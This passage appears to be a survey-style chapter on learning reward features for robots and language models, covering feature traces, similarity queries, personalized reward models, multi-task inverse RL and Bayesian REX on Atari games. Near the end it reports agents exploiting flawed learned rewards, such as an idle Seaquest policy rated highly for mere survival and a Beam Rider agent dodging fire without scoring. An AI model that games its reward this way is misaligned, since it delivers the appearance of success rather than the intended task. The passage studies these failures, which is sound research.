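The rewards built on taught features were closer to the true reward than the deep IRL network's at every amount of data, from one to ten traces or demonstrations. Their error fell steadily as traces were added, while the deep IRL network showed no such trend and its results depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. The team also planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, and the paths planned with the taught features scored better under the true reward.

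Bobu and colleagues then tested a robot that began with no features, using true rewards that depended on one, two or three features. For the three-feature reward, the expert gave 30 traces and three demonstrations, or roughly 1,100 recorded states, while the deep IRL network received 30 demonstrations, or about 1,900 states. When the reward depended only on height above the table, deep IRL eventually learned it well and planned equally good paths. With two or three features, it learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to trade one feature off against another.

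The advantage was much larger in reward error than in behaviour. When one feature was missing, the published test statistics imply that the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the variation in reward error and about 2% of the variation in the quality of planned paths, after allowing for the task and the amount of data. For learning from scratch, the figures are about 22% for reward error and, in the two harder tasks, about 1% for path quality. Part of the gap may come from differences between start and goal positions. Reward error also counts every reachable state equally, while a planned path crosses only a few of them, so a reward can be wrong over much of the space and still lead to reasonable paths.

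Thirty demonstrations are very few for deep IRL, which used about 25,000 trajectories in the driving experiments. Bobu and colleagues accept that more data might remove deep IRL's disadvantage, but the person would have to do more work. The true reward in these tests was also a weighted sum of features that the robot either already knew or learned from the expert. The results therefore show that teaching features saves data when the teacher knows which features matter.

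### When beginners taught the features

To test whether other people could do this, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 participants, all with a technical background. Participants couldn't use the real arm because of the pandemic, so they dragged a simulated one with a mouse. After practising on one feature, each recorded ten traces for the table, the laptop and closeness to a person.

The participants' features were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference between participants and expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), though with only 12 people a real difference could easily go undetected. Participants who did better than average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result, so asking a teacher how well a lesson went might give the robot useful information.

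The team then used the participants' features to learn rewards. An expert supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights, and the deep IRL network again learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot lacked only one feature, the participants' features still gave clearly better rewards than deep IRL. But when it started with no features and had to combine several that participants had taught, Bobu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods.

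They suggest that the interface was partly to blame, because it is hard to judge distances in three dimensions on a flat screen. Several participants said they knew what traces they wanted to give but couldn't produce them with a mouse. The comparison also favoured deep IRL, because an expert provided all its data on the physical robot. Still, errors in several features can add up, and fitting the weights can't repair them. Each feature therefore needs to be better when a robot learns all of them from beginners than when it is missing only one.

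### What a trace takes for granted

The algorithm assumes that a feature's value never rises along a trace. A small lapse, such as a wobble of the person's hand, puts a few pairs in the wrong order, but the correctly ordered pairs outweigh them. Bobu and colleagues say that their own traces met the assumption only approximately.

Some features don't fall steadily as the hand moves away from their highest value. With two objects, for example, a hand moving from one towards the other starts at high values above the first, passes through middling values and reaches high values again. For some of these traces, the expert had to give percentages or turn off sideways halfway along. Features that change abruptly, such as a line the robot must never cross, would also be awkward to teach, because the person cannot lower the value gradually.

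The assumption that all traces share the same extremes is important because the end states mark where the feature stops mattering. To teach closeness to a person, the expert started in front of them and moved the hand further away in front than at the sides. The equivalence loss gave all those end points the same low value, so the network learned a zone that is longer in front. If a beginner carelessly stops at 15 cm on one trace and 30 cm on the next, the algorithm cannot distinguish those stops from deliberate ones.

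A trace should also change only the feature it is meant to teach. If someone raises the robot's arm every time they move it away from the laptop, height explains the order of the states as well as distance does. Starting from different heights helps separate the two. The arm's own measurements create similar problems, because the full description of the arm and objects used 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and networks trained on all of them often learned spurious features. The team cut the list to 36 numbers, covering positions and the orientation of the hand. Even then, training on positions and orientation together noticeably harmed two of the six features.

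The main results therefore come from networks given only positions or only orientations, whichever suited the feature. An automatic test chose the right kind of input about 85% of the time, and a wrong choice made the learned feature worse. Cutting the input further, to the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects, let the network learn the fine structure it had missed. Part of the accuracy thus depends on someone knowing which measurements are relevant, much as it does when features are written by hand.

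Finally, the person has to know what they are teaching. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can work out what bothers them about a robot's behaviour. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just corrected the robot probably knows what they were correcting. They are less confident about abstract features such as comfort, since a person may care about comfort without knowing how to lower it step by step.

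### From object positions to camera data

In these experiments, the network received the exact positions of the laptop and other objects. A robot in a real kitchen has a camera, which may produce a point cloud (thousands of points on the visible surfaces of objects). Learning a feature directly from point clouds takes far more labels than one person can give.

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, avoided this problem by using a simulator, which provides the position, orientation and size of every object. A person first teaches a concept, such as "near" or "upright", to a small network that receives only those measurements. The small network then labels 80,000 random scenes in the simulator. A larger network learns to reproduce these labels from the point clouds alone, so it can work on a real robot, which lacks the simulator's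 measurements. The procedure resembles pre-training on a hand-written obstacle rule, except that a network taught by a person takes the place of the rule.

The person mostly gives yes-or-no answers about scenes that the robot picks. Random scenes are often a poor choice because one randomly placed object is rarely above another. The robot mixes random scenes with ones where the small network's predictions are uncertain and with variations on rare examples it has already found. It also asks a few questions about the concept as a whole, such as whether the sizes of the objects matter, and drops the measurements that don't matter. These questions sped up learning for all nine concepts in the experiment.

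Three of the concepts, "near" and two versions of "above", depended mainly on where the objects were. The other six also depended on which way an object faced, such as whether a mug was upright or which side of a teapot was its front. The test set contained equal numbers of positive and negative scenes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training method | Three position concepts | Six orientation concepts |
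|---|---|---|
| Large network trained directly on the answers | eventually about 70% | no better than guessing |
| Small network first, then 80,000 automatic labels | at least 80% after 500 answers in most cases | at least 80% after 500 answers in most cases |

An expert can give 500 answers in about ten minutes. People can also teach a concept by arranging the objects themselves. This brought accuracy to 80% after about 200 examples, but each example took five times as long as an answer.

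Bobu and colleagues also used the learned concepts to choose where to place objects. In each of 1,000 scenes where the concept did not hold, a program moved one object to the position that the large network scored highest. The new position satisfied the true concept more than half the time, compared with barely more than 10% of the time for several directly trained networks. This is a harder test than labelling because the search tends to pick positions that the network wrongly scores highly. A real robot arm also used the concepts to place unfamiliar objects sensibly, but it sometimes hit the other object because the search did not check for collisions.

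All the answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the true concept. Flipping up to about 10% of them at random did only modest damage, but flipping 25% badly harmed the concepts. Real people are more likely to make consistent mistakes, such as always calling a tilted mug upright. The small network would learn such a mistake and copy it into the 80,000 labels, and the larger network would have no other evidence to correct it.

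### When importance depends on context

A cup's closeness to a laptop matters a lot when the cup is full and hardly at all when it is empty. A weighted sum of closeness and fullness can't express this, because it applies the same penalty for closeness whether the cup is full or empty. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) handle such cases by training a second network on top of each feature. This network outputs a calibrated feature, φ′(φ(s), s), which depends on the original feature and the rest of the state. In the simplest case, it might multiply closeness by fullness. With a weight of −2, a closeness of 0.8 would then lower the reward by 1.6 for a full cup and by nothing for an empty one.

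The weights still determine how features trade off against each other. A person who decides to value speed more can change a weight without reteaching the robot that full cups spill.

To teach a calibrated feature, a person compares two states and says whether the robot respects the feature better in one of them or equally in both. If the stove is off in both states, for example, the person might call them equal even though the robot is directly above the stove in one. Training uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as feature traces, and treats "equal" as a probability of one half. The network learns from the answers which parts of the state make up the context, so the person doesn't have to specify them.

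Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this in three simulated tabletop environments where a robot carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The block varied in weight, the cup in fullness and the utensil in sharpness, and a nearby stove varied in heat. Each environment had three features, such as the angle of the cup or whether the utensil pointed at a person.

They compared the method with joint preference learning, which trains one shared network to predict choices under 10, 25 or 50 different rewards. That network can learn the effects of context, but only indirectly. Both methods first received the same number of answers from a simulated person, then had to learn ten new rewards from a few more comparisons. The table shows how often the learned reward picked the better of two states when context affected all three features. The figures for joint preference learning are for its best version in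 each case.

| Environment | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Joint, 5 comparisons | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Joint, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

When context affected only one feature, the advantage was usually larger, between 5 and 15 percentage points. But in that test the method was given the affected feature in advance and used all 100 initial answers on it, while joint preference learning had to spread them over every feature and up to 50 rewards. The simulated person's reward was also a weighted sum of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes. Calibrated features worked best when the team left them fixed while learning the new rewards. Training them further on a few comparisons lowered accuracy.

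The learned features should not have depended on distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty, but they still did, because random pairs of states seldom included those exact conditions. With a full cup, the laptop feature varied too little with distance, giving low values almost everywhere, even at distances that should have counted as safe.

Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then taught the robot their own preferences in person. They answered 100 questions about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and another 100 about the heat of the stove. Each set took about ten minutes. They then rated the original feature and versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average ratings were 12.3, 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, so most of the benefit came from the first 50 answers. They judged the features from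 pictures, and the study did not use the features to control a robot.

Participants differed on how far the robot should stay from a stove. Seven of the 12 wanted it to stay farther away as the stove got hotter, and the other five each described their own rule. One wanted the robot to stay at least half a counter's width away whenever the stove was on, however hot it was. Another wanted more distance from a hotter stove unless the robot was holding a spatula.

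## Do features learned from some people's choices serve a new person?

A person who teaches a robot with feature traces has to know which feature they are teaching. Comparisons don't require this, because people can prefer one trajectory to another without knowing why, and a network can learn features that explain their answers. But one person will answer only a limited number of questions. If features learned from many people also suited a new person who had contributed no data, the robot would only have to learn that person's weights.

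### One extra feature for one driver

In earlier work with a driving simulator, researchers fitted weights on hand-written features to different people's comparisons and got nearly the same driving style for everyone. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, suspected that the features were too coarse to distinguish between drivers. They kept four of the features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and added a fifth, which a small neural network computed from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the only other car on the road.

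Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories, then a standard set of 75 pairs. For each driver, the network and all five weights were trained together on the first 70 answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. The next 30 answers were used to pick the best five of 40 training runs, and accuracy was measured on the standard set.

Adding the learned feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. With the hand-written features alone, the highest-scoring trajectories were almost identical for all but one driver, who had often chosen to drive backwards. With the learned feature added, the trajectories varied from driver to driver, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

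Katz and colleagues examined one driver's learned feature. It was highest when the car pointed straight down the road and when it was just to the left of the other car, and it fell near the other car and off the road. The hand-written features already covered most of these considerations, but with different shapes. For example, the hand-written heading feature declines gently as the car turns and reaches its minimum when the car faces backwards, while the learned feature dropped to its minimum after a much smaller turn. For some other drivers, the learned feature rewarded turning right, and a large weight on the hand-written heading feature cancelled this out. An engineer therefore can't interpret the learned feature without looking at the rest of the reward.

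The network also could not distinguish being ahead of the other car from being behind it, because it received only the distance between them. When Katz and colleagues added an input that compares the gap between the cars with their difference in speed, they found that this driver preferred to be ahead.

The network has about 600 parameters, a lot to fit to 70 answers. A planner had also optimised every trajectory, including those in the test set, for some weighting of the four hand-written features, so the test could not show whether the network would learn a concern that only matters in other kinds of driving. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to pool the drivers' data and learn one feature for everybody.

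Pooling data across people only makes sense if they can share features while weighting them differently. In *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li and de Rijke (2017) used the same hand-built features for adults and children but fitted separate weights to 3,559 visits by adults to an archaeological museum and 1,135 by children. The architecture feature got a weight of −0.71 for adults and +0.27 for children. Their method required sorting visitors into groups beforehand, and they left open how to adjust to individuals without such groups.

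### Asking which behaviours look alike

One way to learn shared features is to ask people questions whose answers don't depend on what they want. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows a person three robot trajectories and asks which two are most alike. Someone might want a full mug far from their laptop, but an espresso close to it so that the rest of the table stays clear. Ideally, they would judge the same trajectories to be alike whichever drink the robot was carrying.

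A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and d is the squared distance between two such lists. If the person picks A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C, the loss is

L = max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

The loss reaches zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by at least the margin α. Suppose α is 1 and the network places A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1 on a line. Then d(A, B) is 4, the other two distances are 1, and the loss is 8. If training moves B to 0.5 and C to 2, d(A, B) falls to 0.25, d(A, C) rises to 4, d(B, C) rises to 2.25, and the loss is zero.

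Rotating all the lists together leaves every distance unchanged, so no single number in a list has to correspond to something a person would name. A reward that is a weighted sum of these numbers stays the same if the weights are rotated in the same way. To learn a particular person's reward, Bobu and colleagues freeze φ and train a second network on top of it on that person's preferences between pairs of trajectories.

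The tests used two simulated worlds, a small grid and a seven-jointed robot arm, with each arm trajectory described by 2,037 numbers. The simulated people cared about four features, such as the distance to a laptop and whether the cup stayed upright. With 1,000 similarity answers, the learned representation predicted these features better than any alternative, and it gave more accurate rewards for 20 new preferences. On the robot arm, it was no better than an untrained network when it had only 100 answers.

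One alternative learned shared features from the same number of preference answers, divided among 10 or 50 simulated people. In the grid, where the answers totaled 1,000, features learned from 10 people were better than those learned from 50, who had each given only 20 answers. The features from 50 people were worse than those of an untrained network. Untrained features were also often better than preference-trained ones for learning new rewards, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to spurious features in the preference data.

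### Shared features and personal weights

Disagreement between people is a reason to treat them separately. Language models usually learn from a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question to which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single reward would favour the first answer, leaving 49% of people dissatisfied every time.

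Their reward-feature model gives each person h the reward

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt and y the response. Everyone shares the feature network φ, and each person has their own weights w_h. During training, raters compare pairs of responses, and the algorithm fits φ and all the raters' weights together. The data only has to record which answers came from the same rater.

For a new person, the algorithm freezes φ and fits only their weights w, again with the Bradley–Terry model. This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. With 32 features there are only 32 numbers to learn, and the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With too many features, though, training may in effect produce a separate reward model for each rater, with little in common for a new person to use.

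Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the number of raters affects accuracy. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population of users, each compare n pairs. For any fixed model with a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between its average loss on this data and its average loss over the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

[g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))] / 3m, where g = ln(2/δ)

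V₁ measures how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons, and V₂ measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. More answers per rater shrink only the V₁ term. For example, if V₁ is 0.04, V₂ is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, then 20 raters with 500 comparisons each give a bound of about 0.15, and it would stay at about 0.15 even with unlimited answers from the same 20 raters. A thousand raters with ten comparisons each lower the bound to 0.011 with the same total of 10,000 comparisons.

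For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when every rater answers one question. The bound only measures how well the training loss represents the population. It doesn't show that an algorithm can work out a rater's weights from a single answer, so it doesn't contradict the grid experiment, where spreading answers over more people gave worse features. A second bound covers the model that training selects, and it grows as the set of models training can choose from becomes more flexible. When people all agree, separate weights therefore only increase the amount of data the model needs.

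For their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues used a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of chatbot responses and simulated the raters. They wrote formulas for 13 properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater liked or disliked each property and chose between responses accordingly. The model, built on a small language model with two billion parameters, learned its own features without seeing these formulas. The table shows how well it predicted the choices of 500 new raters after training on 60 others.

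| Ranked pairs from each newcomer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A reward model that ignored individual differences scored 62.6%, so it would serve a newcomer who ranks only five pairs better than a personalized model would. The result for 30 pairs is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Accuracy also rose when the team increased the number of raters from 20 to 100, but each rater gave about the same number of answers, so the larger groups also supplied more data.

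Keeping raters separate during training seems to matter. When the team took the averaging model's 1,024 internal features and fitted personal weights to ten pairs from each newcomer, accuracy was only 62.9%. They conclude that features learned from pooled answers don't capture how people differ. Ten answers may also be too few to fit 1,024 weights. Two commercial language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when the prompt included ten of the newcomer's earlier choices. They may have been judging the responses by general quality, which has little to do with the share of adverbs.

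The team also used the adapted rewards to choose the best of up to 40 responses from other language models. Newcomers preferred these choices to the averaging model's, and did so more often as the number of candidates grew. As in the object-placing experiment, searching for the highest score is a stricter test than predicting answers.

### Pooling people who visited different places

Demonstrations have the added problem that people visit only some of the possible states. When a city closes a train line, commuters have to choose among routes they may never have used, and each person's travel records cover only their usual ones. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) fill such gaps with other people's records.

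They assume that everyone acts in the same environment with a different reward, and describe each person's behaviour by a logit for every state and action. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the person is to take that action than a fixed reference action. The low-rank assumption is that k shared functions are enough to describe everybody:

logit_i(s, a) = W_i · Φ(s, a)

Here Φ holds the k shared functions and W_i holds person i's weights on them.

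For example, suppose k is 2 and three commuters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), learned from the stations they use. Cleo has never been to a certain station, but Ana and Ben have, and their logits for taking the bus there rather than walking are 2 and −1. Cleo's logit must then be 2 − 1 = 1, which makes her about 2.7 times as likely to take the bus as to walk. If Ben had not been there either, the second shared function would be unknown at that station and Cleo's logit could be anything, however often Ana or others with her weights went there.

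The method then converts the logits into rewards by removing the part that reflects what people expect to gain later. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the method also assumes that the average reward across actions is known in every state. Under this assumption, the reward depends linearly on the logarithms of the action probabilities, so the program can run the slow calculation once for each shared function and mix the results to get each person's reward. With 128 people and four shared functions, this was up to 13 times faster than treating each person separately.

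Tran and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is how far a policy computed from the learned reward falls short of the best one in the new environment. With probability at least 1 − δ and enough data, it is at most a constant times

(b + b′) / (c₀(1 − γ)) × √(kν log(2(N + SA)/δ) / n)

N is the number of people, S the number of states, A the number of actions and n the total number of observations. The factor ν is larger when one person or one state supplies much of the data, and b and b′ measure how strongly visits in the new environment magnify errors in the logits.

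The factor c₀ measures coverage by comparing an error's size in the observed states with its size across all states, and taking the worst case. If some error could be invisible in the data, c₀ is zero and the bound is useless. To avoid this, nobody has to visit every state, but the people who visit each state must together cover all k directions, as Ana and Ben do, and each person must visit enough states to reveal their own weights.

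The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the low-rank assumption holds exactly and that the effect of actions on the state is known. It also doesn't cover a shortcut in the program, which converts the shared functions directly instead of first turning each person's logits into probabilities. In 12 comparisons, the shortcut did better in five, the exact calculation did better in five and two showed no clear difference.

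The experiments used three simulators and people whose rewards depended on four hidden features. For eight people with 500 decisions each, the table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a person had not visited but others had.

| Simulator | Pooled | Each person separately |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Collecting objects in four rooms | 0.54 | 0.40 |
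| Choosing recommended items | 0.78 | 0.20 |

With only 100 decisions per person, pooling still gave 0.88 on the highway, while the separate fits dropped to −0.11, so they tended to get the direction of the preference wrong. The team also deleted data from the people who contributed most to one direction in certain states. This increased errors mainly in that direction, and by more than deleting the same amount of data from people chosen without regard to direction.

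The researchers measured performance in changed environments only in the recommendation simulator, where they could compute the best policy exactly. Its users tire of a topic after enough clicks. The researchers made each user's favourite topic appear less often, which pushed users into states missing from their own records. For every additional 10% of time spent in such states, policies from separately fitted rewards lost about 17 percentage points of the best achievable return. The pooled method showed no measurable loss (the estimated change was +2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 8.3). When the environment stayed the same, copying users' recorded choices worked about as well.

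### Brevity without formality

Both the reward-feature model and the low-rank method can fit a newcomer only if the earlier people differed in the right ways. Suppose every rater of a chatbot likes brevity and formality equally, though some care strongly about both and others only a little. A single learned feature, brevity plus formality, then explains all their choices. Those choices would not train the network to separate the two, even if it has room for 32 features.

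A new person wants brevity and doesn't care about formality. In each comparison below, the first answer is one unit briefer than the second, so this person chooses it 73% of the time.

| First answer's formality relative to the second | Difference in the learned feature | Newcomer chooses the first | Best fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 73% | 59% |
| −1 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| −2 | −1 | 73% | 45% |

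A positive weight on the learned feature fits the top row, and a negative weight fits the bottom row. In the middle row the feature is equal for both answers, so the prediction is 50% at any weight. If the three rows occur equally often, the fitted weight is about +0.19, and more data from the newcomer would only make that compromise more precise. A chatbot that maximised the resulting reward would write formally, though the newcomer never asked for that.

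If each person's reward is a weighted sum of the same underlying features, the training users' answers only require φ to express the span of those users' rewards, meaning the rewards themselves and weighted sums of them. A new person whose reward lies in that span needs to give a few dozen answers, while one whose reward lies outside it needs new features. The network might retain something useful from its earlier language training, but the raters' choices don't ensure it. In the extreme case, a feature trained on a single driver may combine heading, position and distance in proportions that suit only that driver.

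Adding one rater can be enough to represent the reward of a newcomer who cares only about brevity. If the added rater weights formality three times as heavily as brevity, the training rewards include b + f and b + 3f, where b is brevity and f is formality. The newcomer's reward is then 1.5 × (b + f) − 0.5 × (b + 3f) = b. If the added rater weights formality only 1.1 times as heavily as brevity, the newcomer's reward is still in the span of the training rewards, but the weights are 11 and −10. An error of 0.05 in each learned feature could then add up to an error of about 1, as large as the difference in brevity the newcomer cares about. Raters therefore have to differ substantially in how they weight the features, and there must be at least as many raters as independent features to learn.

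The solution also depends on allowing negative weights. Barreto and colleagues describe a closely related method, LoRe, in which a person's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. If LoRe's basic rewards were b + f and b + 3f, every mixture would reward formality at least as much as brevity, so LoRe still could not represent the newcomer.

The low-rank method needs people whose behaviour spans the shared functions, which is a slightly different condition. Because planning makes behaviour a nonlinear function of reward, a new person whose reward is an exact mixture of two earlier people's rewards may have logits that no mixture of those two people's logits can reproduce. Tran and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually when they chose too few shared functions and levelled off when they chose too many, so choosing too many is safer than choosing too few.

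Similarity questions can work even when people all want the same things. Raters who all like brevity and formality equally could still teach a model to tell the two apart, as long as they see a brief, casual answer and a long, formal one as different. If they judge similarity by how much they like the answers, those two will seem the same, and the model again can't tell brevity from formality.

### How different were the newcomers?

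In the main experiments on the reward-feature model, the newcomers cared about the same 13 properties as the raters, and 60 random combinations of likes and dislikes almost certainly span all 13. The team also drew raters and newcomers from populations with different proportions of likes and dislikes. This reduced the model's accuracy, but much less than it reduced the averaging model's. The properties stayed the same, however, so the features could still represent every newcomer's preferences.

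A further experiment did not guarantee this. Barreto and colleagues took eight existing reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences, and treated each as a person. They learned features from seven of them and adapted to the eighth with 50 comparisons, then repeated this with ten reward models on a second dataset. They kept only pairs on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. In most cases their method matched or clearly beat both the averaging model and its version with personal weights. However, each reward model was an average over many people, and such averages probably differ less than individuals do.

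Tran and colleagues learned the shared functions from a first group of people, then froze those functions and fitted only the weights for newcomers. Enlarging the first group from 8 to 128 people raised the correlation for newcomers by about 0.15 in states they had not visited. The researchers advise choosing a first group that covers all the directions and has plenty of data. All the people were simulated, and in the recommendation simulator everyone's preferences were a mixture of the same four basic ones.

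Of the three teams, only Bobu and colleagues tested real people as newcomers. Ten participants, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated robot arm and then compared 100 pairs of trajectories according to an assigned preference, such as keeping the robot high above the table in a smoky kitchen. When the team learned the representation from nine participants and used it to fit the tenth person's reward, the predictions were almost as good as when all ten had contributed. They were better than with an untrained network (p = 0.043), but the advantage was much smaller than in simulation.

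These new people's preferences involved no new features, because the researchers had told everyone that the two features of interest were the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. Some participants found it hard to judge similarity when both features changed at once. The representation also worked slightly better for the six people whose assigned preference involved both features than for the whole group. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the representation had entangled the two features, which would put anyone who cared about only one at a disadvantage.

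## What do features learned from unlabelled recordings capture?

People have to spend time providing feature traces, comparisons and similarity judgements. Unlabelled recordings are plentiful because cars, robots and games produce them in ordinary use. A network can learn from them by predicting one part of a recording from another, which researchers call self-supervised learning. A video-game recording of 2,000 frames contains 1,999 moves to predict, and almost two million pairs of frames for which a network could estimate the time between them. A person who ranks 12 such recordings from worst to best provides only 66 comparisons.

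*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, a method that combines the two kinds of data. It was used to learn five Atari games, each from 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play, without access to the score. A network trained only on the 66 comparisons from each ranking might overfit them and miss features that matter to the real score, so the method adds four prediction tasks. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) had already listed the same tasks as candidates.

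### Four prediction tasks

The network receives four successive greyscale frames, with the score and remaining lives masked, and reduces them to 64 features φ(s). Small additional networks make the predictions from these features.

| The network predicts | From | This favours | It can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | Features of two successive states | The player's own movement | Anything the action doesn't affect |
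| The next state | Features of one state, and the action | Short-term changes on the screen | Anything that stays still |
| The number of steps between two states | Features of both states | Long-term progress | Anything unrelated to elapsed time |
| The image itself | Features of that image | Everything that covers many pixels | Small details |

The first three columns follow Brown and colleagues' description, and the last column lists what each task, by implication, leaves out. In the Atari version, the second task predicts the next state's features instead of its image. A network could do this perfectly by giving every state identical features, so the other tasks are needed to keep the features informative.

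The action, next-state and time predictions each use a single linear layer on top of φ. This encourages the network to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use, which matters because the reward is also a weighted sum. The image task needs a larger network to redraw the frames.

Brown and colleagues trained their model on all four tasks and the ranking task together, mostly using 60,000 pairs of short clips. Every clip came from the same 12 recordings, so the experiment doesn't test what a large collection of unlabelled play would add. Brown and colleagues suggest exploratory play as another source of training data.

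### Many possible rewards from one set of features

After this training, Bayesian REX freezes φ and infers only the last layer, the weights w in R(s) = w·φ(s). Twelve rankings cannot determine 64 weights, so it collects many sets of weights that fit the rankings. It starts from random weights, changes them slightly and scales them back to length 1. It keeps the change if the new weights make the rankings more likely under the Bradley–Terry model. If they make the rankings less likely, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. Over many rounds, sets of weights appear in the collection roughly in proportion to their probability given the rankings.

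Each round takes very little computation because the features are frozen. The program computes the 64 feature totals of each recording once, so testing a new set of weights takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. A laptop produced 100,000 sets of weights in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL has to train a new game-playing agent for every reward it considers, which took more than ten hours per reward on a graphics processor.

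The same shortcut gives a measure of risk. The program averages a policy's feature totals over 100 games, then multiplies these averages by each sampled set of weights to get a range of possible returns. The researchers report the average of this range and its 5th percentile, which the policy should exceed with 95% probability if the features and the model are right.

### What the prediction tasks added

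Brown and colleagues compared features trained on the rankings alone, on the prediction tasks alone, and on both. In all three cases, they used the rankings to set the final weights. For each kind of feature, they trained one policy on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward. The table gives the better policy's game score.

| Game | Best demonstration | Rankings only | Prediction tasks only | Both |
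|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Features trained without the rankings produced worse play than the best demonstration in three of the five games. Adding the prediction tasks to the rankings helped in Beam Rider and perhaps in Seaquest, made almost no difference in Enduro and Breakout, and hurt performance in Space Invaders. Choosing the better of the two policies also makes the method look better than it is. In Enduro, the other policy trained on the combined features scored only 135, so good features did not guarantee good weights.

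The researchers did not remove the tasks one at a time, so it is unclear from this experiment which of them helped. A further hint that they matter comes from an earlier version trained without all of them. In Beam Rider, it learned to rock the ship left and right to stay between two lanes of enemy fire, which let it survive for a long time but score almost nothing. The full version of Bayesian REX correctly ranked that behaviour below ordinary play.

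The features followed some events that affect the score. In Enduro, a racing game, some features rose when the player's car passed another, which adds a point to the true reward, and others fell when a rival passed the player, which subtracts one. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, broken bricks produced small spikes, but many features only tracked elapsed time. Elapsed time is useful for the third prediction task, but a learned reward can easily rely on it instead of the score when better players last longer.

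In Seaquest, a submarine game, Bayesian REX predicted a return of 56 for a competent policy and 2,472 for one that never pressed a button. The idle policy scored no points, but it survived until the emulator ended the game after 99,994 steps. Dividing each predicted return by the length of the game gives about 0.025 per step for both policies, so the learned reward measured little more than survival time. The 5th percentile of the idle policy's predicted return was 843, still far above the competent policy's 56. Nearly all the sampled rewards therefore shared the mistake, and the program assigned high confidence to it.

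This may be partly because of a rule that rejects any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative total reward. The rule favours rewards that are positive on a typical step, so long games score well. In Beam Rider, the same idle policy also had a high average return, but its 5th percentile was −1,557, so the range of sampled rewards did reveal the risk in that game.

When the team then ranked one recording of idle play below the other Seaquest recordings and resampled the weights, the predicted return for idling fell to −322. The features had stayed frozen, so they must already have contained enough information to distinguish idling from playing. The earlier rankings had lacked a comparison that would make the weights reflect that difference.

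### Good predictions without the laptop

A different failure occurs when the features leave out what the person values. Suppose a robot learns from recordings of people guiding its arm past a laptop while it holds a cup. A network can predict every action perfectly from the arm's positions before and after, without representing the laptop. Because the laptop stays still, representing it doesn't help predict the next state's features either. The network can also estimate the time between two frames from the arm's progress along the route alone.

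Even with the image task, φ can leave out the laptop, although it is in the picture. If the laptop sits in the same place in every recording, the part of the network that redraws the image can learn to draw it there every time, so φ doesn't need to encode it. φ can also leave out small things that change. In an 84 by 84 image, the coffee in the cup might cover six of the 7,056 pixels, and a flickering television in the background might cover 400. With only 64 features available, tracking the television reduces the error much more than tracking how full the cup is.

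Redrawn images are also an unreliable guide to what φ contains. In Space Invaders, they showed the enemy ships but left out the player's ship, which the network needs to predict actions. Brown and colleagues think the features probably include the player's ship, but that the redrawing network didn't use this information.

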